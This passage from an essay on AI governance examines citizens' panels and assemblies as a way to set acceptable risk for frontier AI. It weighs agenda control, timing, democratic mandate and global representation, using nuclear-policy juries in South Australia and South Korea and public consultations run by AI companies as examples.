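Control of the agenda is a more serious worry. In the exercise with OpenAI, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of the 136 statements that people voted on. The damage was limited because participants had written all of the top five. But the moderators also removed a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", because they could not act on it. That is understandable when the aim is to design tests for AI models, but in an exercise on risk tolerance it would rule out the answer that no risk is acceptable. By contrast,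 the South Australian jury could reject nuclear waste outright because its question included the words "if any".

Organisers can also influence a result without excluding anything. In one proposal, the Swiss assembly's members ask for lasting funding for AI research and name EPFL, which hosted and helped fund the assembly, as a possible recipient. They may well have reached this view independently, but outsiders can't be sure.

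Timing can have a similar effect. In 2020 a panel of 145 South Koreans considered whether to expand storage for spent fuel at the Wolseong nuclear plant, and 81.4 percent were in favour. The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee* explains that the existing storage was due to fill up in March 2022 and that construction would take 19 months, so work had to begin almost at once. Rejecting the expansion therefore risked shutting down the plant. A panel on AI that meets after companies have spent billions on a model would be in much the same position.

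South Korea's sourcebook and South Australia's first jury suggest some safeguards for citizen panels. Opposing sides can write the evidence, and a separate group of citizens can choose the questions. Panel members should also be able to call their own witnesses.

### Mandate, and the rest of the world

Voters don't elect the members of a citizens' panel and can't vote them out, so people who weren't selected might reasonably ask why they should accept what 100 strangers decided. World Nuclear News, which covers the nuclear industry, raised a version of this complaint in *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, arguing that the supposedly random jury was weighted towards people who had opted in.

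A company can't supply a public mandate by commissioning citizen panels, because it can drop the results whenever it likes. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, recalls in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. A model that used them gave less biased answers in some areas. But a small internal team, with help from a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Landemore also advised an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to develop ways of consulting the public, and she says it never came close to what the company's reach could have supported.

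A legislature can convene a panel and promise to vote on its conclusion and to publish reasons if it disagrees. The resulting limit would bind people because their representatives had adopted it, and the panel's vote would be evidence of what an informed public would accept. Ireland could try this soon. A parliamentary committee there recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

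A referendum would give a limit even more authority, but most voters would not have spent eight days on the evidence and might overturn the panel's conclusion as a result. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin explores whether automated facilitation could let far more people deliberate, and whether it would affect how they vote. Until a whole electorate can deliberate, a legislature will have to choose between a panel that is better informed and a referendum that includes more people.

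Even a perfect national panel could not accept a risk on behalf of someone in another country, such as a farmer in Malawi. Refusing the risk would be easier to justify to him than accepting it, because a model that is never released can't hurt him, although he would also miss its benefits.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both companies and governments. They argue, partly on practical grounds, that the United States and China each fear the other will race ahead if they slow down, so each needs assurance from someone it can believe. Evaluators who judge companies against the companies' own thresholds can't provide that. There are smaller precedents for cross-border panels. In November 2026, for example, a panel of European citizens gave recommendations to the EU (European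 Commission, *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*).

Americans might be more willing to accept such a body than their politicians assume. In the 2025 survey by Sargent and colleagues, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10. Yet people who placed more importance on monitoring the most capable systems were also more likely to trust a multinational partnership to run them.

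A global assembly chosen by lottery would need to be large. In an assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to population, the United States would have about four seats and Malawi would usually have none. With 1,000 members, Malawi could expect two or three. Members from some countries might be afraid to contradict their governments, even in a private vote. Landemore expects any global agreement on AI from such a process to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the Declaration, but governments face consequences for ignoring it.

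A panel chosen by lottery cannot include people who will be born in 2100. The organisers could assign a few members to speak for them, give those members their own experts and time to question the other members, and publish how they voted.
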